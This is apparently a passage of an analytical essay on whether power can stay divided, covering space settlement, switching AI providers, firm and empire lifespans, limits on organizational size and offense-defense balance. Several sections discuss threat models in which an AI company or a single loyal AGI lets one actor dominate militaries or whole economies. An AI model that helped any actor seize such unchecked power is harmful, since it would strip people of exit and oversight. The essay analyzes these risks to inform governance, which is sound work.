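Settlements in space would give people more places to go, but a ruler of Earth might not let anyone leave. Forethought argues that a dominant institution could have the resources for enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling uninhabited parts of space. Preventing settlement would probably be one of the easier tasks, because large launches are hard to hide.

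While several powers can launch rockets, none of them can stop departures from the others' territory, so people will be free to leave Earth only as long as power there stays divided. Space settlement therefore cannot substitute for that division, though at most it could let people who leave early enough keep some independence after the division ends.

A right to leave Earth would also not guarantee anywhere to live. Rousseau, whom Hirschman quotes, imagined that a savage who lost a fight over his dinner would look for food elsewhere. Settlers on Mars could not do that, because they would have to bring or make their air, water and food. For a long time they would probably also need supplies from the planet they were trying to escape. They would need companions too, and Nozick observes that a community may fail because too few people want to join it. A treaty that gave everyone the right to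 emigrate would not help people who could not afford the ship or whom existing settlements turned away.

Settlers in space might find it harder to leave than they had on Earth, because whoever controls the ships and air supply of a sealed habitat controls its people. Empty land has not always made people free, either. Hirschman cites the theory that plentiful land encouraged slavery where lords needed labor, since workers who could farm for themselves had to be forced to serve anyone else.

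A colony that was far enough from Earth to be safe, and that its settlers could defend, would also be too far away to take in many refugees or compete with Earth's rulers. It might preserve other values, but it would not make people on Earth any freer.

### Leaving an AI provider

If a company changes how its AI system behaves or raises the price, people who depend on the system may also want to leave, and they can move to a competitor. The company would lose their fees, so it has a reason to care whether they leave, which a ruler with automated labor would lack. A few large business customers who compare systems closely could keep a provider in check for all its users, much as informed movers are supposed to keep a town in check for all its residents.

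Customers who switch providers can take some things with them more easily than others. Documents and saved conversations are fairly easy to copy, though another company's system may make poorer use of them. Instructions that a business has refined for one model may work badly on the next, and the business must test them all again. Software agents that rely on the provider's own tools need rebuilding. If the business has paid for extra training of a closed model, it can usually keep its training examples but not the trained model, whose parameters stay with the provider. Each of these obstacles raises *k* or *c*, and a provider can raise either on purpose. Common formats and a legal right to export data would lower them.

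Users gain more independence by running a model themselves. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw or alter copies already downloaded. Users can keep their copy unchanged or retrain it. But they need hardware and skilled staff, and the model is usually less capable than the best closed ones. Although most users would rent the hardware, many companies can host the same open model, so leaving a host is much easier than leaving the sole owner of a closed model.

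Choice among providers gives little protection if every provider must follow the same government's rules, or if all of them train their models toward the same values. It also protects only customers, and someone whose government uses AI to watch them did not choose the system and cannot cancel it. As Hirschman worried, exit can also weaken the pressure on those who run a service to improve it, because the customers most able to leave and run their own models are often the ones whose complaints a provider would have taken most seriously.

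## How long do dominant firms last?

Being able to switch AI providers is less useful if one company stays far ahead permanently. Business history gives some idea of how long such leads last. The comparison between Europe and China rests on two cases, but economists have followed whole groups of large firms for up to a century, including the failures that company histories tend to leave out.

### The giants of 1912

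*Die Überlebenschancen der Großen* (Hannah, 1998) traces the world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912, by stock-market value, to 1995. They had been joint-stock companies for 32 years on average, and the largest, US Steel, had 221,025 workers. In 1995, 21 of them were still among the 100 largest, and 52 were still independent companies of some size. A quarter had disappeared through bankruptcy, merger or nationalization within the first 33 years.

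Hannah (1997), in *Marshall's 'trees' and the global 'forest'*, also compared each company's value in the two years, after adjusting for the general rise in US share prices. Only 28 had survived and grown, while disappearance and decline were the most common outcomes. The average company did slightly better than hold its value, but only because of a few great successes, such as Burmah (BP's ancestor) and Procter & Gamble, whose descendants were eight or nine times their original size.

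US Steel was not in the top 100 in 1995, though it could have lost almost nine-tenths of its adjusted value and still made the list. The economist John Kay notes in *Size and Scale 1* that by the late 1990s it was no longer the largest steel company. Only General Electric, Exxon and Shell are in his top dozen for both periods. Some of the others were in declining industries, such as railcars and sewing machines, but that only partly explains the turnover. Two of the 1912 leaders sold cigarettes, and Philip Morris, which hardly anyone had heard of in 1912, overtook both in that business.

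### An exit rate and a half-life

Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025), in *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, compared *Fortune* magazine's lists of the largest American companies in 1955 and 2018. Of the top 388 industrial firms in 1955, 21% were still on the list 63 years later. If the same fraction *q* of the remaining firms drops out each year, then

(1 − q)^63 = 0.21

The 63rd root of 0.21 is about 0.9755, so *q* is about 2.5% a year. The half-life *h* is the time it takes for half of the firms to leave:

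h = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9755 ≈ 28 years

The answer depends heavily on whether firms absorbed by other companies count as having left. Another 21% of the 1955 firms had become part of a company on the 2018 list. Counting them as survivors lowers the exit rate to 1.4% and raises the half-life to 50 years. Ma and colleagues warn that this overstates persistence, since some acquired firms were already failing. National Steel, for example, was bankrupt when US Steel bought it.

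Ordinary listed companies disappear much faster. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 and found a half-life of about a decade. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation for 8%. The typical company's risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age. That risk should fall with age if firms had anything like MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which each secure period makes the next one longer. However, Daepp and colleagues think that more firms may live to a great age than a constant risk would predict.

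International data also suggest that a minority of firms are unusually durable. *Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms* (Faccio and McConnell, 2020) covers the 20 largest firms in each of up to 75 countries. By 2018, 13.6% of the leaders of about 1910 were still in their country's top 20, compared with 25.0% of the leaders of 1980 and 43.8% of the leaders of 2000. The same calculation gives half-lives of roughly 38, 19 and 15 years. The shorter recent half-lives don't necessarily mean that turnover has sped up. Firms that only just make a top 20 tend to drop out early, so a short study period gives a shorter half-life than a long one, which also includes later decades when mostly durable firms remain. The three samples also cover different sets of countries.

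Individual firms can also be replaced while the same generation of firms remains dominant. Ma and colleagues found that companies founded between 1880 and 1920 were the most common among the largest American industrial firms in 1917, in 1955 and again in 2018. The median age of the leaders rose from 30 to 57 and then to 98. Yet of the 137 firms from that generation on the 2018 list, only 50 had been among the leaders in 1955. Ma and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which mass production becomes cheaper to adopt and firms get more efficient with experience, which gives early adopters a lasting advantage. Germany had a similar generation, but Britain and American retailing did not.

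This matters for lock-in because firms founded in the same period may have a lot in common. If the leading AI companies of the 2020s all trained their systems toward similar values, those values could outlast all of the companies.

### Falling down a ranking and losing a monopoly

Studies of company rankings do not directly measure how long a firm held power over a market. A company can drop out of a ranking while keeping its monopoly if other industries grow faster, or remain very large after losing its monopoly.

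The most widely quoted figures come from Innosight, a consultancy, which calculated that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had been there for an average of 33 years in 1965 and 20 years in 1990. It forecast an average of 14 years by 2026. Its parent company, Huron, later forecast 15 to 20 years for this decade and reported that 20 companies left the index in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020. If 20 of 500 companies leave each year, the average stay is 25 years. An average of 14 years would require about 36 departures a year. Many companies also leave the index because another company buys them, which may make the buyer more dominant.

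Profits come closer to measuring market power. In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), the economist Dennis Mueller found that two decades of competition only partly eroded the high profits of large American manufacturers. A company can even profit in ways that cause its decline. The economist George Stigler suggested that US Steel had done well by charging high prices and gradually giving up customers to new rivals. Hannah doubts that this explains much of the decline among the 1912 giants, because most of the shrinking companies he examined seemed to have poor profits and desperate managers.

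Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. New oil fields then allowed competitors such as Gulf and Texaco to enter the market, and Standard's share had fallen to about two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its breakup. A year later, the largest fragment, Jersey Standard, was the world's second-largest industrial company. Under the name Exxon, it was still the third-largest in the late 1990s.

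For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the American telephone system as a monopoly that the government regulated and largely protected. Microwave radio made it cheaper for a newcomer, MCI, to offer long-distance calls, but MCI needed permission from regulators. An antitrust settlement separated AT&T from its local telephone companies in 1984. One of those companies later bought AT&T and took its name, which helps explain why Faccio and McConnell list AT&T among the firms that have remained powerful since the early 1900s.

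IBM dominated mainframe computers. The US government sued it in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, so the state did not end IBM's dominance, although the suit may have made the company more cautious. Small computers did more to weaken it. IBM launched its own personal computer in 1981 with a Microsoft operating system and an Intel processor, and other manufacturers were soon selling machines that ran the same software. Much of the power IBM lost went to Microsoft and Intel, which became dominant suppliers themselves.

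De Beers kept diamond prices high for most of the twentieth century by controlling the sale of most of the world's rough stones. Its hold weakened mainly through entry, as producers in Russia, Australia and Canada sold more of their stones independently, and in 2000 it gave up trying to manage the world's supply. De Beers lasted longer than Standard Oil or IBM, presumably because its rivals had to find diamond mines and couldn't compete just by inventing a better product, as IBM's rivals could.

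Governments can prolong dominance as well as end it. Faccio and McConnell found that a large firm of about 1910 was 11.5 percentage points more likely to be in its country's top 20 a century later if one of its directors or officers had sat in the national government or parliament. The average chance was 13.6%, so this is a large difference. The advantage was smaller in countries open to foreign trade and capital, where a weak firm would have had trouble surviving on its connections. This suggests that the connections themselves helped, and that connected firms were not simply better run. Innovation and sharing directors with other firms had less measured effect.

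The largest firms also risk being taken over by the state. Hannah (1996), in *La evolución de las grandes empresas en el siglo XX*, calls nationalization the greatest risk that the giant firms of 1912 faced and says the risk grew with a firm's size. Governments at some point nationalized every Russian, Mexican and French company on his list.

### Has big business become more secure?

*Size and Scale 2* (Kay and Hannah, 1998) said that large firms' share of total output was not rising, but later research on the United States points the other way. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon et al., 2024) found that the largest 1% of American corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in recent years. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The number of firms in the top 1% grows with the total number of corporations, so these figures do not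 mean that a fixed handful of companies took over. But the paper found a similar pattern within the largest businesses alone.

Economists disagree about why concentration has risen. David Autor and co-authors (2020) attribute much of the recent increase to "superstar" firms that win customers because they are more productive. Jan De Loecker and co-authors (2020) emphasize market power. They estimate that the average American firm's prices were 21% above marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) in 1980 and 61% above it in 2016. Critics reply that the estimate depends on which expenses count toward marginal cost. Over the longer period, Kwon and colleagues find that concentration rose together with output growth, which fits economies of scale better than it fits monopolists holding back production.

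Both explanations could be right in different industries, and neither shows how easily a newcomer could replace the leaders. A superstar firm that wins customers by being better may still become hard to dislodge. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that young American firms have become less dynamic since the 2000s, which is some evidence of slowing. If fewer young firms are growing into serious rivals, the effect on turnover among dominant firms might take decades to appear.

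### AI companies in late 2026

The leading AI companies are closely matched. Ajeya Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Each of the three has had the best public model at some point since early 2024. But the group is small. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, counted four substantial providers of closed models.

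Open-weight models trail by somewhere between a few months and most of a year:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
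- *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, calculated that the best open model of mid-2026, GLM-5.2, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier.

The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Single releases also change the figures a great deal. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap's peak, nearly ten months, in December 2024, while the 17-benchmark comparison puts its smallest gap one month later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. All these estimates compare released models, so they leave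 out anything companies have not yet released.

If freely released models lag only a short time behind the leading company's, a company that exploits its lead will soon face competition from models that nobody can withdraw. The lag will stay short only as long as someone with enough money keeps giving good models away.

The companies that supply AI developers with computing power have fewer rivals than the developers do. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has no commercial competitor for the most advanced type. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide well over half of the world's cloud computing. The leading AI model could change hands every few months without any of these companies losing its position. A supplier or government that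 cut off the chips could also hold back several AI developers at once.

The AI industry is too young to have a meaningful turnover rate. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and at the *Fortune* companies' exit rate of 2.5% a year, a leading firm would have about a 90% chance of lasting four years.

### Why firms are a poor guide to rulers

A government that faced the same 2.5% risk every year would have less than a one in ten billion chance of lasting a thousand years, so nobody would need to worry about permanent lock-in. But this assumes that the risk stays constant, and a ruler trying to rule forever would use his power to reduce it.

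Large firms can do little to reduce turnover by force, because they operate under states. US Steel could buy a rival or undercut its prices, but it could not lawfully arrest the rival's managers or seize its mills. US Steel's engineers could quit and join a competitor, and the courts would protect the competitor's property. These protections partly explain the high turnover among large firms. Faccio and McConnell found that dominant firms last longer where governments restrict entry, and a firm that could enforce its own restrictions might last longer still.

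The English East India Company came closest to being such a firm. It conquered much of India with its own army and ruled there for about a century. The British state, rather than a competitor, ended its power. Parliament ended its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a great rebellion. Even with an army, the company depended on a charter from a stronger state, and when its rule ended, the people of India could not choose their next ruler.

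An AI company might not be subject to a stronger state. Cotra thinks that a company with sole access to a vast workforce of superintelligent AI could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the US military. It is uncertain whether a lead of a few months could grow that large, but if it did, we could infer little from the fate of US Steel about how long the company would stay in power. A government might nationalize the company first, as governments did with many of the giants of 1912, which would end its dominance by transferring its AI to an organization that already has an army.

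## What limited the size of empires and firms, and does AI remove the limit?

No state has ever ruled much more than a quarter of the world's land. The British Empire reached that share around 1920 and had lost most of its territory fifty years later. Firms also stop growing long before they own a whole economy, even in industries where no law would prevent it. Rivals are part of the reason, but growth also makes an organization harder to run, because the work of controlling it and gathering information can grow faster than the organization itself. These administrative diseconomies of scale have helped keep power divided without anyone intending it. If AI removes them, keeping power divided will take deliberate effort.

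### Distance and delegation

In *Size and duration of empires*, Taagepera (1978) listed the three largest states in the world at intervals from 3000 BCE onward, measuring most of their areas on maps in historical atlases. Area is only a rough guide to power, since a huge empire may be mostly desert, but estimates of ancient populations are largely guesswork.

Until about 700 BCE, no empire in his data was larger than 1.3 million square kilometers, roughly the size of Peru. A circle of that area has a radius of about 650 km. A mounted messenger without fresh horses along the way could cover at most 100 km a day, so news from the border took about a week to reach a ruler at the center. Rulers tended to lose control beyond that distance, because governors without close supervision became independent princes.

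Persia broke through this limit. By 500 BCE it covered 5.5 million square kilometers, which put its borders about 1,300 km from the center. Relays of fresh horses sped up the king's messages, but Taagepera thinks the Persians must also have learned to delegate power in a way that let them take it back, by attaching it to an office that passed from one holder to the next. In *Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)* (2024), he and Miroslav Nemčok add that the Persians split power within each province.

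The data for this period are shaky. Taagepera credits the Medes, who came before the Persians, with 3 million square kilometers in 600 BCE. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) reports that its writer spent five years reading about ancient Persia and first met the claim that the Medes had reached the Indus in an article that relied on those lists. If the Medes are excluded, the jump in empire size still appears, but about half a century later.

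Empires grew sharply again after 1600, when European states conquered distant peoples faster than those peoples could acquire European technology. The telegraph later cut the time for a message to cross the world from months to hours. Faster messages let governments reach further but did not make their subjects willing to stay, and the overseas empires broke up in the age of the telegraph, the radio and the airplane. Taagepera's explanation is that these empires had depended on the technological weakness of the people they conquered, which was temporary.

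Over the long run, the largest states have still grown. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), Taagepera calculated the effective number of separate states, a count that gives more weight to states with larger areas. It fell from nearly a million to 24 over 5,000 years. If that trend continued, there would be a single world state around the year 4000. The projection assumes that the ability to govern at a distance will keep improving at its historical pace, and AI could easily change that pace.

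### How long empires last

Samuel Arbesman (2011) took 41 of Taagepera's empires, all from before 600 CE, and found that their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their average lifespan was 298 years and the median 210. The chance that an empire lasts at least *t* years was close to

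P(t) = e^(−t/298)

Under this formula, an empire of any age has about a 1 in 300 chance of collapsing each year, so about 3.5% of empires would last a thousand years.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found instead that, across hundreds of premodern states, the risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. The disagreement may come partly from definitions. The list Ciliberti used counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but treats every Chinese dynasty as a new one. He also notes that his test failed to find a departure from the exponential pattern, which doesn't prove that there is none. Neither study found that empires became safer with age, which MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" would require.

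Whether empires fell because they had become too big to administer is harder to establish. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, argue that many did. Let *x* be an empire's territory, *t* the number of years since its peak (negative before the peak), *r* its natural growth rate and *b* the rate at which its administrative burden grows. Then

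dx/dt = r × x × (1 − e^(bt))

The empire grows until its peak, while the burden term e^(bt) is below 1, and shrinks afterwards, when the term is above 1. The curve fits 14 empires fairly well. For Britain, *b* is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles every ten years. Roman and colleagues compare this with the growth of Britain's Colonial Service, which expanded by 5–7% a year, from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

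The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The burden in the equation grows with time and does not depend on territory, so the model cannot test whether size causes the burden. The Colonial Service more than doubled after 1938, when the British Empire was already past its peak. The curve also fits Nazi Germany about as well as it fits the Mughal Empire, though foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Roman and colleagues set aside Rome, whose administration, in their view, grew along with its territory. If so, good organization held off the burden in Rome for centuries.

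Ciliberti's data suggest that empires collapsed from outside causes. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size and stayed there until they suddenly collapsed, while only longer-lived ones shrank first. He suspects that invasions, climate crises and other rare shocks caused the collapses. The evidence that distance and disloyal governors limited how far empires could reach is therefore better than the evidence that administration brought them down.

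### People who want different governments

Large countries can spread the cost of an army, courts and embassies over more taxpayers, but they also contain more people who disagree about what the government should do. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore modeled this trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997).

In a simple version, people's preferences are spread evenly along a line. Each country takes in a stretch of length *s* and puts its government in the middle. A government costs *k* however many people it serves, so the cost per person is *k/s*. The average person is a distance of *s*/4 from the middle and loses *h* for each unit of distance. The total cost per person is

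k/s + hs/4

which is lowest when s = 2√(k/h). If disagreement becomes four times as painful, the best size for a country halves.

Alesina and Spolaore concluded that democratization leads to secessions, because people far from the government can vote to leave. The result is generally too many countries, since those who secede ignore the higher costs they leave to others. Their 1995 working paper adds that a suitable redistribution scheme could prevent this, presumably by compensating people the government serves badly. Free trade also favors small countries, because their firms no longer need a large home market.

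AI could shift this balance in either direction. Cheap automated administration would lower *k* and make small countries easier to run. But *h* limits a country's size only if unhappy people can do something about it. *The Economics of Political Borders* treats states under self-interested rulers separately from democracies. A self-interested ruler cares about discontent mainly because it may lead to revolt or lost revenue. If loyal machines policed the provinces and did their residents' work, he could govern people however much they disagreed with him.

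### Control that leaks away

A company can dismiss employees who dislike its aims, so the limits on its size need a different explanation. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed one such limit to the layers of management between the head of a firm and its workers.

Suppose every manager can supervise eight people. Each extra layer then multiplies the workforce by eight. The pyramid has about one manager for every seven workers however tall it gets, so the number of managers needed does not by itself limit growth. But control weakens at each layer, because subordinates misunderstand some of their instructions and neglect others to suit themselves. If a fraction *p* of the intended control survives each handover, then *pⁿ* survives *n* of them.

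| Handovers | Workers at the bottom | Control left if p = 90% | Control left if p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 59% | 95% |
| 8 | 16.8 million | 43% | 92% |
| 11 | 8.6 billion | 31% | 90% |

If each layer preserves 90% of the intended control, adding a layer multiplies the wage bill by about eight but useful output by only 7.2, so each unit of output costs about 11% more. The firm should stop adding layers when the other advantages of size no longer outweigh this increase. If each layer preserves 99%, the increase is only about 1%, and a single firm could direct more workers than there are people on Earth while keeping nine-tenths of the intended control overall.

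Real firms have stayed well below that. Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002) reported that no American business had more than a million employees or ten levels of hierarchy at the time of the research. Walmart now employs about two million people, but this is a modest advance, since doubling the workforce in this pyramid adds only a third of a layer.

Williamson's limit depends on how managers supervise. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz later showed that if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size, because employees then have a reason to work well all the time. In 1967 few employers could have watched people unpredictably at every level, but software that reads every message and records every keystroke makes this much easier. Some of the limit could therefore disappear while the workers are still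 human.

### Knowledge at the edges

Even if workers obeyed every order, they would know many things that the head of the firm did not. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this problem the center of his case against central planning in a 1945 essay. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Hayek replied that the board could never get the information. A shipper knows which trucks are about to travel half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what stock is left over. Much of this knowledge is out of date by the time it reaches a ministry, and some of it is hard to put into words.

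*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) separates Hayek's claim that local knowledge cannot be sent to the center from his claim that no single mind could process it all if it were. Either problem would be reason enough to leave decisions to the people on the spot, so AI would have to overcome both to make central control the better choice.

### Workers who share one aim

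The boldest case that AI will remove the limits on size is a short 2019 post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Many industries already reward size. A large producer spreads its fixed costs over more sales, and a network is worth more when it has more users. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because they can then supply one another without a markup. Dai thinks companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people.

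Much of that cost comes from people wanting different things. Managers monitor employees who might shirk, departments hide bad news, and ambitious people spend time trying to look useful. If every worker were an AGI trying to do what the chief executive wants, nearly all of this would disappear. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. He thought it plausible that some countries would nationalize everything and put it under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and then outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

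Such an AI would also make a better governor than any Persia had, because it would not want to become an independent prince. In Williamson's terms, *p* would rise because nobody would bend an instruction to suit himself. It might still fall short of 100%, since an AI that wants to obey can misread an instruction or act on old information. Dai's claim covers only the costs that come from differences in values, and it assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably loyal.

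### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig address the part of the problem that loyalty does not solve. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. All three can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighborhood likes to eat. Either headquarters owns both cafés (central ownership) or each manager owns one (local ownership). Ownership determines what people can keep if they fall out, which affects how hard they try beforehand.

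Two quantities decide which arrangement is better:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one.
- The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could still produce with her own café and no headquarters.

The three divide the profits by a rule called the Shapley value. Each receives what he or she would add to the profits on arrival, averaged over all the orders in which the three could arrive. A manager arrives before headquarters in half of these orders, after headquarters but before the other manager in one sixth, and last in one third.

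Call the value of her extra effort *v* when she and headquarters have only her café to work with. If she owns the café, the effort earns her αv when she arrives before headquarters and *v* when she arrives just after it. If headquarters owns both cafés, she earns nothing by arriving first, because she has no café, but λv by arriving just after headquarters. When she arrives last, ownership makes no difference. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make the effort if

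λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2

which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds. It can also be better when the condition fails, if the contribution of headquarters is especially valuable.

With α at 0.2, λ has to be above 1.6, so running the cafés together must make a manager's effort more than 60% more valuable. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough, but if she could do just as well alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than four times as valuable.

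The result changes to favor local ownership when knowledge is local, in Hayek's sense. Suppose that only a café's own manager knows how to run it. When the other manager is absent, headquarters gets nothing from owning his café, so the λ in the inequality drops to 1. Central ownership then has no advantage to offset the manager's loss of independence.

AI can reverse this by making the knowledge transferable. It can turn paper records into searchable data, learn unwritten skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns in sales or payments that no shopkeeper would notice. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose headquarters can use checkout data to learn more about local demand than Hayek thought a distant executive could. Once headquarters has both the knowledge and the café, the original condition applies again.

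They model Hayek's other claim, the limit on processing, by supposing that headquarters can keep track of only *K* out of *N* cafés. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ would have to exceed 12 if headquarters could handle only ten cafés, but would need to be only slightly above 1.2 if it could handle all 100. More computing power could therefore change the outcome even if coordination became no more useful.

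The model may understate the change, because it assumes a human manager who needs to be motivated. If AI runs both the café and the headquarters, the manager's incentives no longer matter. But AI can also spread knowledge outward, so that a café owner with a good AI system could have the purchasing and accounting skills of a large chain without joining one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but expect headquarters to keep its advantage where the cafés depend heavily on one another.

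The economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm explains why the net effect is hard to predict. A firm does a job itself when that is cheaper than finding, instructing and checking an outside supplier. Better communication makes both options cheaper, so it could lead to larger firms or to more outsourcing. So far states and firms have mostly grown. If dealing with outsiders cost almost nothing, thousands of separate companies might coordinate so closely that they behaved like one, and their number would then be a poor measure of how divided economic power was.

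### The evidence so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest examples of centralization come from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of their sector has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the private sector, the share held by an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

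Nearly all of this evidence is about ordinary computers. It shows that cheaper information can favor large firms, but an AI able to do a manager's whole job might have different effects. Rising concentration also has other possible causes, including weak competition. The only direct test of AI management in these sources is a small online shop that Anthropic let a language model run in 2025. The shop did not make a profit, but that is weak evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

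### What could still keep organizations apart

If Dai is right, a country that puts its economy under one system gains an advantage over other countries only if they cannot or will not do the same. Several countries with similar AI could all do this, and none would have to fall behind. The most likely result would then be a few very centralized powers, unless one of them conquered or outgrew the rest. Countries would still compete with each other, but a citizen of any one of them might have only one employer, supplier and source of news.

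Size may also have disadvantages even when every worker is loyal. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI may take the form of many specialized services instead of one general agent. If so, a collection of specialists might outperform copies of a single system. Copies also share weaknesses. If one misreads a certain kind of contract, the others will probably misread it too, so having them check each other's work won't help. As a design becomes more common, rivals have more to gain from finding and exploiting its flaws.

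This is a good reason to use different kinds of AI but a weaker reason to expect them to have different owners. One government could run a thousand specialized systems that all serve the same ruler. Specialization would preserve divided power only if the systems belonged to different people or had different aims.

Delay has a similar effect. Stock traders put their computers beside the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a rover on Mars has to steer itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local for this reason even in a fully automated economy. They add that no plan can foresee everything, especially when other machines keep creating new situations, so local systems will need some freedom to act. But a rover that steers itself is not a rival to NASA, and local machines that share the center's aims can likewise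 make many decisions while power stays concentrated.

Delay would matter more if distant machines or settlers had aims of their own, but even then only over enormous distances. Ancient rulers lost control about a week's journey from the capital. Light reaches Neptune in about four hours but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. If a week's delay were still the limit, one government could control the whole solar system but nothing beyond it.

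For now, limited computing power and gaps in what AI can learn protect local decision-making. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention human advantages in physical dexterity, reading faces and handling rare cases with little data, and they expect these advantages to shrink. Laws may last longer. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can keep data out of a central pool, and licensing can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also prefer a human judge. These protections depend on a government that wants to keep them, and that government might itself be centralizing decisions.

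A monopoly also loses outside tests of its performance. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private owners to trade machines and land, these goods would have no market prices, and planners could not tell whether they were using them well. A single AI that owned everything would face the same problem. It could set up contests between its own divisions or calculate prices itself, but it would be choosing the rules by which it judged its own performance. An ordinary firm that uses its resources badly loses customers to a competitor, but a world monopoly could waste a large part of what it produced and stay in power, because nobody outside it would be able to do better.

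## Does a balance of power depend on defense being easier than attack?

Conquest is the most direct way for one power to eliminate the others, so the survival of several poles depends partly on how much conquest costs. Political scientists call this the offense-defense balance. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If a country has spent $100 billion on its defenses and an invader would need $300 billion to overcome them, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage. If $50 billion is enough, the ratio is 0.5, and even a much poorer neighbor could afford to invade.

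A high ratio protects equally strong countries better than weak ones, because even at a ratio of 3, a country can conquer a neighbor by spending more than three times as much.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is less of a problem for individuals, who can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Two countries that only want to keep what they have can therefore end up in an arms race or a war.

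The cost of defense affects how far an arms race escalates. Suppose one country adds $10 billion to its forces, and each side can restore its safety for half of what the other has just spent. The neighbor adds $5 billion, the first country responds with $2.5 billion, and the combined increase never exceeds $20 billion. If restoring safety instead costs one and a half times what the other side spent, the neighbor adds $15 billion, the first country adds $22.5 billion, and the race continues until one of them runs out of money.

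It also matters whether striking first is an advantage. If it is, a country that expects war has a reason to start one, even if it would have preferred peace. If defense is stronger, the same country can wait behind its fortifications.

Easy conquest can reduce the number of independent powers even without a war. Jervis notes that vulnerable states have more reason to join larger ones. Wars also tend to be short when offense has the advantage, so states have to form alliances in peacetime, which makes a division into two camps more likely.

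Jervis combines the cost of attack with a second variable, whether a state can tell its neighbor's offensive forces from defensive ones. The result is four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis everyone has a reason to strike first. | The dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often be secure at the same time. |
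| **Forces look different** | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may pay. An aggressor's preparations give some warning. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

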